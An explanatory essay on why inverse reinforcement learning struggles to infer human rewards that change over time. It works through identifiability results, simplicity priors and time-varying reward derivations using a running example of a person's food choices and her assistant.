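# Why changing human rewards are harder to infer: preference drift, learning and error

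## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a goal as a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. An IRL algorithm instead starts with the behaviour and looks for a score that would account for it. Economists have an older version of the idea, called revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the machine-learning version in 2000, and researchers have since applied it to animal behaviour and to tasks, such as driving, that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify.

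How accurate an inferred goal needs to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the aim is only for a machine to copy a demonstration, the inferred goal need not be the demonstrator's actual goal, provided it helps the machine copy. Accuracy matters more for an assistant that acts on a person's behalf, because it will pursue the inferred goal in situations where the person has never shown it what to do.

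### Rewards, policies and planners

A reward function, written R, is a numerical description of how much a person values each action or outcome. A policy, written π, is what the person does, or how likely they are to do it, in every situation, including those that never come up. Both are used in the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. The model consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

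In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the process that connects what a person values with what they do. The planner p, which includes the person's biases, turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function. A human planner presumably returns a worse policy, with systematic errors.

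Most IRL work picks a simple planner in advance. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational one, under which a person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and when β is large the person picks the best action nearly every time.

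Consider an example adapted from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The paper gives no figures, so suppose that Alice chooses each evening between a healthy meal and fast food, and that she chooses fast food 27% of the time in the first month. With two options, the Boltzmann formula for the probability that she chooses fast food simplifies to σ(β·Δ), where Δ is the value of fast food to her minus the value of the healthy meal, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If β is 1, 27% corresponds to Δ = −1. The assistant would conclude that Alice prefers the healthy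 meal by one unit and that her fast-food evenings are noise.

### Rescaling, too few environments, unknown irrationality

That conclusion could go wrong in several ways, and some are much more serious than others.

The mildest has to do with units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same behavior is optimal for an agent who values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 as for one who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number (as in switching from dollars to cents), doesn't change what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also use the term for the case of an agent who values everything equally. Any behavior is optimal for such an agent, so watching an optimal agent can never rule out the possibility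 that it cares about nothing. For Alice, the scaling problem shows up in β. Her 27% fits Δ = −1 with β = 1, and it also fits Δ = −2 with β = ½. She prefers the healthy meal either way, which is all an assistant needs to know to choose between the two meals.

A second ambiguity comes from watching a person in too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. An observer can't tell which is true from this maze alone. When the walls are moved, the observer discovers that the agent prefers y if x is eleven or more steps away and y is four or fewer. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment can recover an optimal agent's rewards over d states to within ε, using a number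 of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). Their procedure first compares states in pairs to find the best and the worst. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between those two extremes, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. They concede that nobody has such control over a real agent's surroundings.

Similar results hold for agents that choose with some randomness. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. They show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant, while behaviour in one environment under one discount factor does not. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational policy in a single environment determines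 the reward except for two kinds of change. An observer can shift reward between earlier and later steps so that the shifts cancel out, or spread it differently over an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Neither change affects the ranking of policies as long as the environment stays the same. But if the effects of actions change even slightly, two reward functions that ranked policies identically can come to disagree as much as any two reward functions could.

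So the ambiguity from too few environments can be resolved, at least in principle. But all of these results assume that we already know the agent's planner, whether it is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or random in some other specified way, and only need to infer R.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case where the planner is unknown too. People depart from rationality systematically, through inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness, false beliefs and many other failings. An observer must therefore infer both the planner p and the reward R from the policy π alone. Observing more environments does not obviously help, because π already describes behaviour in all of them.

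### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy, and so can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. (Their proofs use policies without randomness, but the framework can accommodate one that merely looks random, as Alice's does.) A planner and a reward function that together reproduce the observed policy form a decomposition of it, and they call such a pair compatible with the policy. The observer's task is to pick the right decomposition.

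Their Theorem 1 shows that compatibility alone cannot identify what someone wants. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Whatever Alice orders, some planner makes it consistent with her wanting to be healthy, wanting to be ill, or wanting to maximise the world's supply of cardboard packaging.

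Behaviour can still be evidence against a particular planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fitted a conventional IRL model, which assumed unlimited attention, to a simulated driver with limited attention. The model had the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and it could add extra rewards and tune both the discount rate and the noise in the driver's choices. It still could not capture the driver's behaviour. An observer who assumes a restricted family of planners may therefore discover that the family is wrong. Under Theorem 1, an observer who makes no such assumption cannot rule out any reward function.

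An assistant that does not know R has no policy that is safe under every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents whose reward signal may be faulty in arbitrary ways. The result concerns regret, which is how much less a policy earns, by the true reward function, than the best policy would have earned. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

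The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. By Theorem 1, the observer cannot exclude either one. Suppose the assistant's policy earns V under R, and the most and least any policy could earn under R are M and m. The assistant's regret is then M − V. Under −R, the same policy earns −V and the best available policy earns −m, so the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be at least half of that. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between M and m, then M − m is the largest regret possible, and the bound follows.

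Everitt and colleagues illustrate their version with a household robot that gets a maximal reward reading whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited the sensor, or the shower reading may be correct and the reading for baking cakes corrupt. Without further information the robot cannot tell which, and whichever activity it chooses may be the bad option.

This result is a worst-case bound, and it does not give the probability of the worst case. It also depends on allowing every reward function as a candidate. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, since they had allowed any relation between observed and true reward. The usual response to theorems of this type is to favour simple hypotheses, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why that response fails here.

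### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. An observer guided by Occam's razor would look for the decomposition with the shortest program. But some absurd decompositions have very short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples, which they call degenerate.

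The first pair combines a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so Alice orders her meals without wanting anything. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that assigns 1 to each action π would take and 0 to every other. Alice then wants exactly the meal she orders each evening, for its own sake, and is never mistaken. The last combines a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward function that penalises exactly what Alice does, so she orders every meal because she detests it.

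Each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward function yields π and takes one short instruction, and turning π into any of the degenerate pairs takes another one or two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this on the condition that the programming language is a reasonable one in which such basic operations are brief. The condition is needed because complexity depends on the language. One could design a perverse language in which the correct decomposition of Alice is the single character "0" and everything else takes pages.

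A further proof concerns a decomposition that is not obviously absurd. It negates both the correct planner p and the correct reward function R for Alice. The negated planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Given −R, it therefore produces the same policy π that p produces given R. Negating both adds very little to program length, so the pair (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R). Under (p, R), Alice wants to be healthy and is moderately good at it, while under (−p, −R) she wants to be unhealthy and is bad at it to the same degree. An assistant that settled on (−p, −R) would always work against her.

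Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some fixes. If complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length, the degenerate pairs still have low complexity, although for two of them this requires planners that can read a reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar complexity would exclude all three pairs, but one could then use one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest, spreading the complexity as evenly as the rule requires.

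The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the reasonable decomposition, the one people would endorse, is more complex than the degenerate ones. It gives three arguments for this, some better than others.

Human bias is intricate, which is one reason to think that any reasonable decomposition of behaviour into wants and habits of thought is complex. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to contain the size of every such effect in every situation. But human policies are complex as well, and what matters is whether the decomposition is more complex than the shortest program that produces the policy. The shortest program for Alice's behaviour may run through something like her wants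 and her habits of thought, and nothing in the proofs rules this out. A degenerate pair, which has to contain her policy, would then contain that program too, and would be no simpler than the reasonable decomposition.

Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, does better on this point. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing a case for one side. If two competent judges can split the same policy differently, at least one of the splits contains information that the policy does not, and encoding that information takes a longer program. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't show that the extra length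 is large. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers, economists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences without finding one, which they describe as indicative but not proof.

Even if the conjecture is false and the reasonable decomposition is among the very simplest, the negated pair would differ from it in length by only a few symbols. A preference for simplicity could then distinguish Alice's wants from their exact opposites only by that small difference, which depends on the choice of programming language.

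### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or reasonable planning that observation cannot supply. Calculating how likely a policy is, given a reward function, requires averaging over the planners the person might have, and that average is undefined until somebody says how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. On this view, the facts about what Alice orders do not by themselves imply what would be good for her by her own standards.

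People infer what others want fairly well, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. For example, someone who sees Alice grimace as she reaches for the crisps does not seriously consider that she might be trying to damage her health and doing it badly.

Boltzmann rationality is also a strong normative assumption. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes it can recover a person's full ranking of policies despite a wrong value of β, but not despite any other mistake about the planner. If the observer only needs to learn which actions are best, the model works for any planner that gives every action some chance and the best action the greatest chance. Weaker assumptions and other sources of information are possible. The method in *Supervised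 Reward Inference* (2025) infers rewards from behaviour that may be suboptimal in arbitrary ways, but it needs a training set of behaviour already matched with rewards. An observer might also examine how a person reaches decisions, an idea that Armstrong and Mindermann sketch in an appendix. Each of these approaches relies on something beyond the observed behaviour to choose between the rewards that could explain it.

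### Alice in the third month

So far Alice has had one policy. Suppose now that by the third month she orders fast food 73% of the time. To describe the change, add a temptation term b to the formula, a pull towards fast food that is no part of how much she values it:

P(fast food) = σ(Δ + b)

With β at 1 and no temptation in the first month, at least three accounts fit both figures.

| What changed | Month 1 | Month 3 | Share of fast food |
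|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes | Δ = −1, b = 0 | Δ = +1, b = 0 | 27%, then 73% |
| Her beliefs about health effects | Δ = −1, b = 0 | Δ = +1, b = 0 | 27%, then 73% |
| The strength of temptation | Δ = −1, b = 0 | Δ = −1, b = 2 | 27%, then 73% |

We can infer only the sum Δ + b from her orders, so a mixture of changes would also fit. For example, Δ might have risen to 0 while b rose to 1. The first two accounts have the same values of Δ and b. In one, Alice has come to care less about her health or to enjoy burgers more. This is preference drift, a change in the reward function itself. In the other, she cares about health and flavour as before but now believes that fast food does her less harm, so she expects more value from it. This is learning, a change in beliefs while the reward over outcomes stays fixed, and it counts as learning whether or not the new belief is true. Growing temptation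 is error, a departure of behaviour from the person's reward and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme has only two components, and both the new belief and the temptation would go into the planner.

A standard Boltzmann model does not include b, so fitting it to the third month gives Δ = +1 whatever happened. If the temptation account is right, this estimate has the wrong sign, because Alice now most often picks the option she values less. A planner that does this does not meet even the less strict of Skalse and Abate's two conditions.

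A helpful assistant should act differently under each account. If Alice's tastes have changed, it would naturally order the fast food, although Carroll and colleagues ask whether the earlier Alice, who wanted such requests refused, keeps some authority over the later one. If her beliefs have changed, the assistant should check whether the new belief is correct. If it is, perhaps because she has read a sound study or had good news from her doctor, the assistant should order what she asks for. If it is false, the assistant should tell her so before she chooses. If temptation has grown, she still values the healthy meal more, by the same margin as in the first month, so the assistant should follow her original instruction and make the healthy meal easier to order.

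## What changes when the reward may vary over time

If the planner is unrestricted, every reward function fits whatever Alice does, so letting her reward change from month to month adds no new candidates for any one month. It still makes the ambiguity worse, because the observer can no longer pool her choices from different months or treat a change in her behaviour as a sign that something other than her reward has changed.

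### What a constant reward provides

Pooling matters because monthly records are short. Suppose the true probability that Alice orders fast food is 27%. An estimate from thirty evenings has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, while one from 360 evenings has a standard error of about 2. If her reward may differ each month, only that month's thirty evenings are direct evidence about it, and the observer could easily mistake a real change from 27% to 35% for chance variation.

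Observing more choices per month would fix that, but it wouldn't help explain a change that is clearly real, such as the move from 27% to 73%. Write p_t, R_t and π_t for Alice's planner, reward function and policy in month t, so that p_t(R_t) = π_t. An observer who assumes that both the planner and the reward are constant must expect the same policy every month, so the third month refutes the assumption. An observer who assumes only a constant planner must conclude that the reward changed, while one who assumes only a constant reward must conclude that Alice's planner, which includes her beliefs and temptations, changed. An observer who makes neither assumption can't tell which of them changed.

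So if an observer assumes that Alice's reward is constant and concludes that she learned something or made a mistake, her orders alone don't establish this, because the assumption had already ruled out drift. Assuming a constant reward may still be sensible over a few weeks, but it is much less safe over a decade.

### Reversing one month at a time

Armstrong and Mindermann decompose a single policy. Extending this to sequences is not in their paper, but it needs only their definitions. Suppose Alice follows the policies π_1, …, π_T in T successive months. A sequence of planner-reward pairs (p_t, R_t) is compatible with these policies if p_t(R_t) = π_t in every month. Theorem 1 applies to each month separately, so a compatible sequence of planners exists for any sequence of reward functions, even one in which Alice wants to be healthy in odd months and ill in even ones.

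The number of negated pairs also grows. In the static problem, an observer can replace (p, R) with (−p, −R), which gives two sign patterns. With a separate pair for each month, the observer can negate any selection of months, which gives 2^T patterns for T months. Twelve months give 4,096 patterns, and in all but two of them Alice's wants reverse at least once relative to the original account.

A preference for short programs does little to remove these patterns. A program for the original sequence needs only one more instruction, to negate both components from month m onwards. The instruction is brief, and picking m from twelve months takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Even an arbitrary pattern of reversals takes only twelve bits, one per month. Under the usual conversion of program length into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so specifying m makes any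 particular reversal twelve times less likely. But there are twelve such reversals, and together they have as much prior probability as a single reversal would if specifying m took no bits. Since every pattern reproduces Alice's behaviour exactly, no amount of data will change their relative probabilities.

Most of the patterns are absurd, and a human observer would use normative assumptions to dismiss them, but one is plausible. Let p and R be the Boltzmann planner and the reward function that fit Alice's first month. Her 73% in the third month is what p returns for −R, so her preference may have reversed while her planning stayed the same. The negated planner −p also returns 73% for her original reward R, and in this two-way choice a temptation of b = 2 has exactly the effect of negating the planner. The drift and temptation accounts of Alice's third month are therefore negations of each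 other, and most people would find both believable.

A changing reward can always be rewritten as a fixed one, but this doesn't make it easier to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can encode a person's whole history. A single function can then assign a value to every combination of history and action, and Alice's current liking for burgers becomes the value that this function assigns to a burger after everything that has happened to her so far. No history occurs twice in one life, so the function can take unrelated values in the first month and the third, and calling it fixed rules nothing out. To rule anything out, the observer has to assume that the reward ignores most of the history and depends only on, say, the meal and Alice's health, which is the assumption of a constant reward again.

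Economists use a related device to represent learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in econometrics, describes how a model of sequential choice can include the person's current beliefs in the state. Her choices can then change as she learns while her reward function stays the same. But an observer who sees only what Alice orders doesn't see her beliefs.

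### Assuming a known planner

Much of the IRL literature avoids these problems by assuming the planner is known. We can then calculate exactly how much ambiguity a changing reward adds.

The Boltzmann planner can also be described as entropy-regularised. At each step the person receives her reward plus λ = 1/β times the entropy of her choice probabilities, and she maximises the expected discounted total. Entropy measures how evenly she spreads her choices.

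Researchers differ on what the randomness represents. Econometricians reach the same formula by assuming that people always take the best action, and that on each occasion every option carries a bonus or penalty that the person can see and the observer can't. On this reading, Alice chose fast food on some evenings in the first month because it was the better option for her then, perhaps after a long day at work, rather than by mistake. IRL researchers instead assume that people directly prefer to randomise, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any reason to care about randomising. The econometric version already contains a reward that varies from evening to evening. This variation is manageable because econometricians assume that, given the observed state, each evening's bonuses and penalties are independent of the last evening's, whereas drift persists from one evening to the next.

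The derivation takes a few lines. Let V_t(s) be the most that the person can expect from date t onwards, starting in state s, and let γ be the discount factor. The value of taking action a is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + γ·E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over the possible next states. The person's choice probabilities are

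π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ)

where V_t(s) = λ·log Σ exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ), which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and substituting for Q_t gives

r_t(s,a) = λ·log π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) − γ·E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

Suppose the observer knows everything on the right except V. The observer can then choose any numbers v_t(s) for the dates before the last one, keep the final value fixed, and use the formula with v in place of V to define the rewards. We can check that these rewards produce the same behaviour by working backwards from the last date. If the person's true value at date t+1 is v_{t+1}, then Q_t(s,a) = λ·log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s). Because the probabilities sum to one, her value at date t is v_t(s), and her choice probabilities are π_t. The same step applies at every earlier date. Each choice of v therefore gives its own sequence of rewards, and all of these sequences produce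 the same behaviour.

Cao and colleagues give the same formula for time-dependent rewards, with v free at every date except the last. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to infinitely many states and actions. In their setting, which has no discounting, two reward sequences lead to identical choice probabilities exactly when they differ by v_t(s) − E[v_{t+1}(s′)] for some v that is zero at the end. When v is zero everywhere, r_t = λ·log π_t, which they call the myopic reward. A person with this reward would care only about the act itself and value each act by the logarithm of how often she does it. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a person.

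The free numbers have a concrete meaning in Alice's case. Suppose she wakes up well after a healthy meal and unwell after fast food. Let e be how much more she enjoys eating fast food than the healthy meal, and let h be how much being well for a day is worth to her. With γ and λ both set to 1, her choice depends on the difference Δ = e − h. Her first-month value of −1 could be 2 − 3 and her third-month value of +1 could be 2 − 1, in which case she has come to care less about being well. The third-month value could instead be 4 − 3, in which case she has come to enjoy fast food more. Or h could be zero in both months, with e moving from −1 to +1, which is the myopic account. So an observer who knows Alice's planner and is certain that her preferences drifted still can't tell which preference changed.

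The difference matters when her circumstances change. If a restaurant had offered a burger in the first month that did not make her unwell, she would have ordered it 88% of the time with e = 2 but only 27% with e = −1.

With n states, k actions and T dates, the rewards consist of nkT numbers. The policy provides only n(k−1)T independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves nT numbers free once the final value is fixed. With ten states, four actions and twelve dates, the observer needs 480 numbers and gets 360, so 120 are free. Cao and colleagues make the corresponding count for a constant reward and a policy that never changes. In that case, the observer needs 40 numbers and gets 30, so ten are free.

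### Recovering a constant reward

An observer can infer still more when the reward is constant and the final date is known. Behaviour then changes as that date approaches, because less future is left to consider, and the observer can tell from the change how much the person had been acting for the sake of the future. For example, Alice might eat well until a blood test and then stop, even though her reward function stays the same. In the example with twelve dates, the observer has 360 numbers from which to work out 40 unknown ones.

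Cao and colleagues prove that this is enough under three conditions. First, the observer must know the reward attached to the final state. Second, there must be some single number of steps after which the person could be in any of the states. Alice fails this condition if she always alternates between a shopping day and a cooking day. The observer can then add c to the reward for every shopping day and subtract c/γ from the reward for every cooking day without changing anything she does, so her behaviour can't reveal which of the two she enjoys. Third, different sequences of actions must produce as many linearly independent patterns of time spent in the states as there are states. If all three conditions hold, behaviour determines an unchanging reward up to a single added constant. If the third fails, the reward remains ambiguous.

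The conditions can be easy to meet. In one of the paper's examples, which has three states, A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. Seven steps starting from A are enough to meet them.

The theorem applies only if some constant reward fits the policy. Most policies that vary over time fit none, since 40 unknowns can't usually satisfy 360 equations. So if the planner is known, behaviour can show that a constant reward is wrong. This is the best evidence for drift that behaviour alone provides, but it depends on the assumption about the planner being right, because a constant reward would also fail to fit if Alice's beliefs changed or her temptation grew.

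Changing rewards also weaken a remedy from the static problem, which is to watch a person in two sufficiently different environments. The remedy works only if her reward is the same in both. Alice can't be at home and on holiday at once, so comparing her in the two settings means comparing her at two different times. If her reward has changed in between, there is no common reward to recover. Cao and colleagues state their result for two agents who share a reward function, which suggests comparing different people instead, but that requires assuming that those people want the same things.

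### Few switches or few features

A constant reward may be too strict an assumption, while a freely varying one leaves 120 numbers undetermined. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, try two assumptions in between. One is that the reward is constant except for rare switches. The other is that the reward at every date is a weighted sum of the same few features, with only the weights changing.

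For the first assumption, Shehab and colleagues look for the reward sequence with the fewest switches that reproduces the observed policy. Their algorithm starts at the last date and extends a stretch backwards for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour in it. Checking this only requires solving linear equations, because r and v enter the formula linearly once the policy is known. When no constant reward fits, the algorithm marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that no other sequence that reproduces the policy has fewer switches. Counting back from the end, the algorithm puts each switch as early as any solution could, so another solution with equally few switches could in principle date Alice's change later.

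The proof relies on the fact that whether a constant reward fits a stretch does not depend on what value the person expects at the end of it. One way to see this is to add the same function of the state, δ(s), to v at every date in the stretch, including the end. The reward then changes by δ(s) − γ·E[δ(s′)], which is the same at every date, so a constant reward remains constant. (The printed proof changes the reward at the final date only, which would stop it being constant. The conclusion still holds by this other route.)

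They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 cells. The agent had five possible actions and fifty steps, and its reward switched five times at random. By the formula above, 1,250 numbers would be left undetermined without further assumptions. The algorithm found all five switches when given the agent's exact policy, but needed a great many samples when given only samples of the agent's behaviour. The last column measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average for random guessing.

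| Simulated runs observed | Average switches found (true number: 5) | Agreement with true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm never found too many switches. When data are limited, it accepts any reward within an error margin around the estimated policy, and a wide margin lets a constant reward fit a stretch in which the true reward changed. Shehab and colleagues present this as a virtue, since the algorithm falls back on a simpler explanation when the data are uncertain. But an observer who wants to detect drift will miss real changes.

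These figures are for this grid and a strict confidence level of 99.99%, and a smaller problem would need fewer runs. But a person lives through each evening only once, and so supplies only one run. To estimate Alice's policy on a particular date from many runs, the observer would need many people with the same reward on that date.

The test of shared features used an agent with one reward for reaching home and another for reaching water, whose weights drifted at random. Minimising the number of features directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a convex stand-in, the nuclear norm. Given the agent's exact policy, the method recovered both features and their changing weights well. However, many sets of features fit equally well, so the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. An observer of a real person doesn't know the true features,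 and so would learn that two things drive the person's behaviour but not that they are home and water.

They then moved the learned rewards to grids with new obstacles and measured how well the resulting policies predicted an agent with the true reward. On a log-likelihood scale where higher is better, the true reward scored −1.250 in the grid with blocked passages and their method scored −1.252. A method that ignored drift by assuming a constant reward scored −1.324. An older method for drifting weights scored −1.355, though it could handle far fewer demonstrations. Both did worse than reusing the agent's old policy without inferring a reward, which scored −1.285. In a grid with sticky cells, their method again came closest to the true reward, and assuming a constant reward again did worse than reusing the old policy.

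The researchers did all of this with a simulated agent whose planner they knew exactly. A preference for simple reward sequences can help in that case, because changes in the planner can't explain differences in behavior. It would not prevent errors by an observer who had the planner wrong. If Alice's temptation rose suddenly and stayed high, the algorithm would wrongly infer that her reward had changed.

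Other recent methods also depend on an assumption about how rewards change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which a snake chases a reward that reappears elsewhere each time the snake collects it. The method assumes that the points where one pursuit ends and the next begins are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that keeps adjusting its estimate, so it can follow a reward that jumps at unknown times. With such an algorithm, any lasting change in behaviour is treated as a change in the reward.

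Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, 2026) train a neural network to infer from the history so far which of several goals an agent is pursuing at each step. They report that it predicts unseen behaviour better than competing methods, and take this to suggest that both animals and artificial agents switch between discrete goals. Better predictions are weak evidence of goal switching, because every reward sequence that the formula allows predicts the same behaviour equally well. A model in which the agent's beliefs switch while its goals stay fixed might do so too.

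### Whether the person sees the change coming

In the derivation, Alice's value V_{t+1} depends on the rewards she will actually have from date t+1 onwards. This implicitly assumes that she knows how her reward will change and plans for it.

In the earlier version of the example, Alice's enjoyment of fast food stays at e = 2, while the value she places on a day of being well falls from h = 3 to h = 1. On the last evening before the change, her choice depends on whether she foresees it. If she does, she already values tomorrow's health at 1, so her Δ is 2 − 1 = +1 and she orders fast food with probability 73%. If she doesn't, her Δ is 2 − 3 = −1 and the probability is still 27%.

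Now suppose that Alice doesn't foresee the change but the observer assumes that she does. Suppose also that the observer has her later rewards right, at e = 2 and h = 1, and is looking for one constant reward to cover the earlier period. On that last evening she orders fast food 27% of the time, so e minus tomorrow's h must be −1. Because the observer believes that she values tomorrow's health at 1, the observer concludes that e is 0. To fit the other evenings, h must also have been 1 throughout the earlier period. Alice actually came to care less about her health while her enjoyment of fast food stayed the same, but the observer reports that she came to enjoy fast food more and that her concern for her health never changed.

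The inferred date of the change is still correct, but the rewards inferred on either side of it are wrong. By the shift argument above, a constant reward fits each stretch of her behaviour whether or not she foresaw what came next, so her lack of foresight creates no false switches.

Alice might also foresee a change in her rewards and not accept it. A person described by the formula adopts her future rewards as her own, so she never has a reason to restrict her later choices. Removing an option deletes a term from the sum inside V_t(s), which can only lower it. But Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, which under the formula made her worse off by her own standards. The natural explanations are that she expected to be tempted to act against what she would still want, or that she expected her wants to change and judged the later meals by what she wanted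 when she gave the instruction. The formula rules out both explanations, and her instruction doesn't show which is right.

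## Preference drift or learning

Suppose we could rule out temptation as the explanation for Alice's third month, so that her Δ really has gone from −1 to +1. We would still need to know whether her tastes changed or she learned something. She might have learned a fact about the food, for instance that the burgers are less fatty than she had assumed, or a fact about herself, that she would always have liked burgers but had hardly ever eaten one. By the definitions used here, her tastes did not change in the second case, because her reward function stayed the same and only her beliefs about it changed. Most people, perhaps including Alice, would still say that her tastes had changed.

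### Explaining changed behaviour with stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defend the extreme position that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They read the title, Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes", to mean that one doesn't argue about tastes for the same reason one doesn't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

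Stigler and Becker define utility over "commodities" that a household makes for itself out of goods, time and skill, rather than over the goods it buys. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that people want the appreciation of music, and that practice lets a listener get more appreciation out of each hour. The effective price of appreciation falls, so she consumes more of it, with the same tastes as before. With heroin, past use reduces the euphoria that a dose produces, so the effective price of euphoria rises and the user gets less of it. But if his demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, he takes more heroin to make up part of the loss. On this account, his use grows although his tastes are fixed.

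Their treatment of advertising comes closest to Alice's case. Stigler and Becker argue that advertising changes what consumers know, or think they know, about how well a product serves the desires they already have, whereas John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that it exists to create desires. In their simplest version, a consumer who buys a quantity x of a product gets Z = g·x of what she wants, where g is the amount she believes each unit provides. If the product costs p, each unit of Z costs her p/g, so a more favourable belief works like a price cut. Alice may therefore order more burgers because her g for burgers has gone up, even though what she wants from dinner hasn't changed.

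Stigler and Becker treat stable tastes as an assumption to be judged by how much it helps economists to explain, and don't claim to prove it. They object to changing tastes because these provide "endless degrees of freedom". This is a reasonable complaint, given how many reward sequences fit the same behaviour once rewards may vary freely. However, their own approach has a similar weakness, because a listener's skill and a consumer's beliefs, unlike shop prices, usually can't be observed. If we may assume an unseen rise in g whenever Alice orders another burger, then stable tastes can also explain any sequence of orders.

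The approach makes predictions when there are data on prices. For example, a tax should reduce addicts' consumption only a little if the addiction works like heroin and a good deal if it works like music. But this tests whether past consumption raises or lowers the effective price, on the assumption that tastes are stable.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) distinguishes fundamental preferences from derived ones. A fundamental preference ranks fully specified outcomes. A derived preference ranks actions whose outcomes may be uncertain, so it also depends on beliefs. In standard rational choice theory, fundamental preferences never change, and new information can change only derived ones. Preference drift here means a change in fundamental preferences, while learning changes only derived ones. When Alice picks a meal without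 knowing exactly what it will do to her, she reveals a derived preference, so her orders can't show whether a change in them came from drift or learning.

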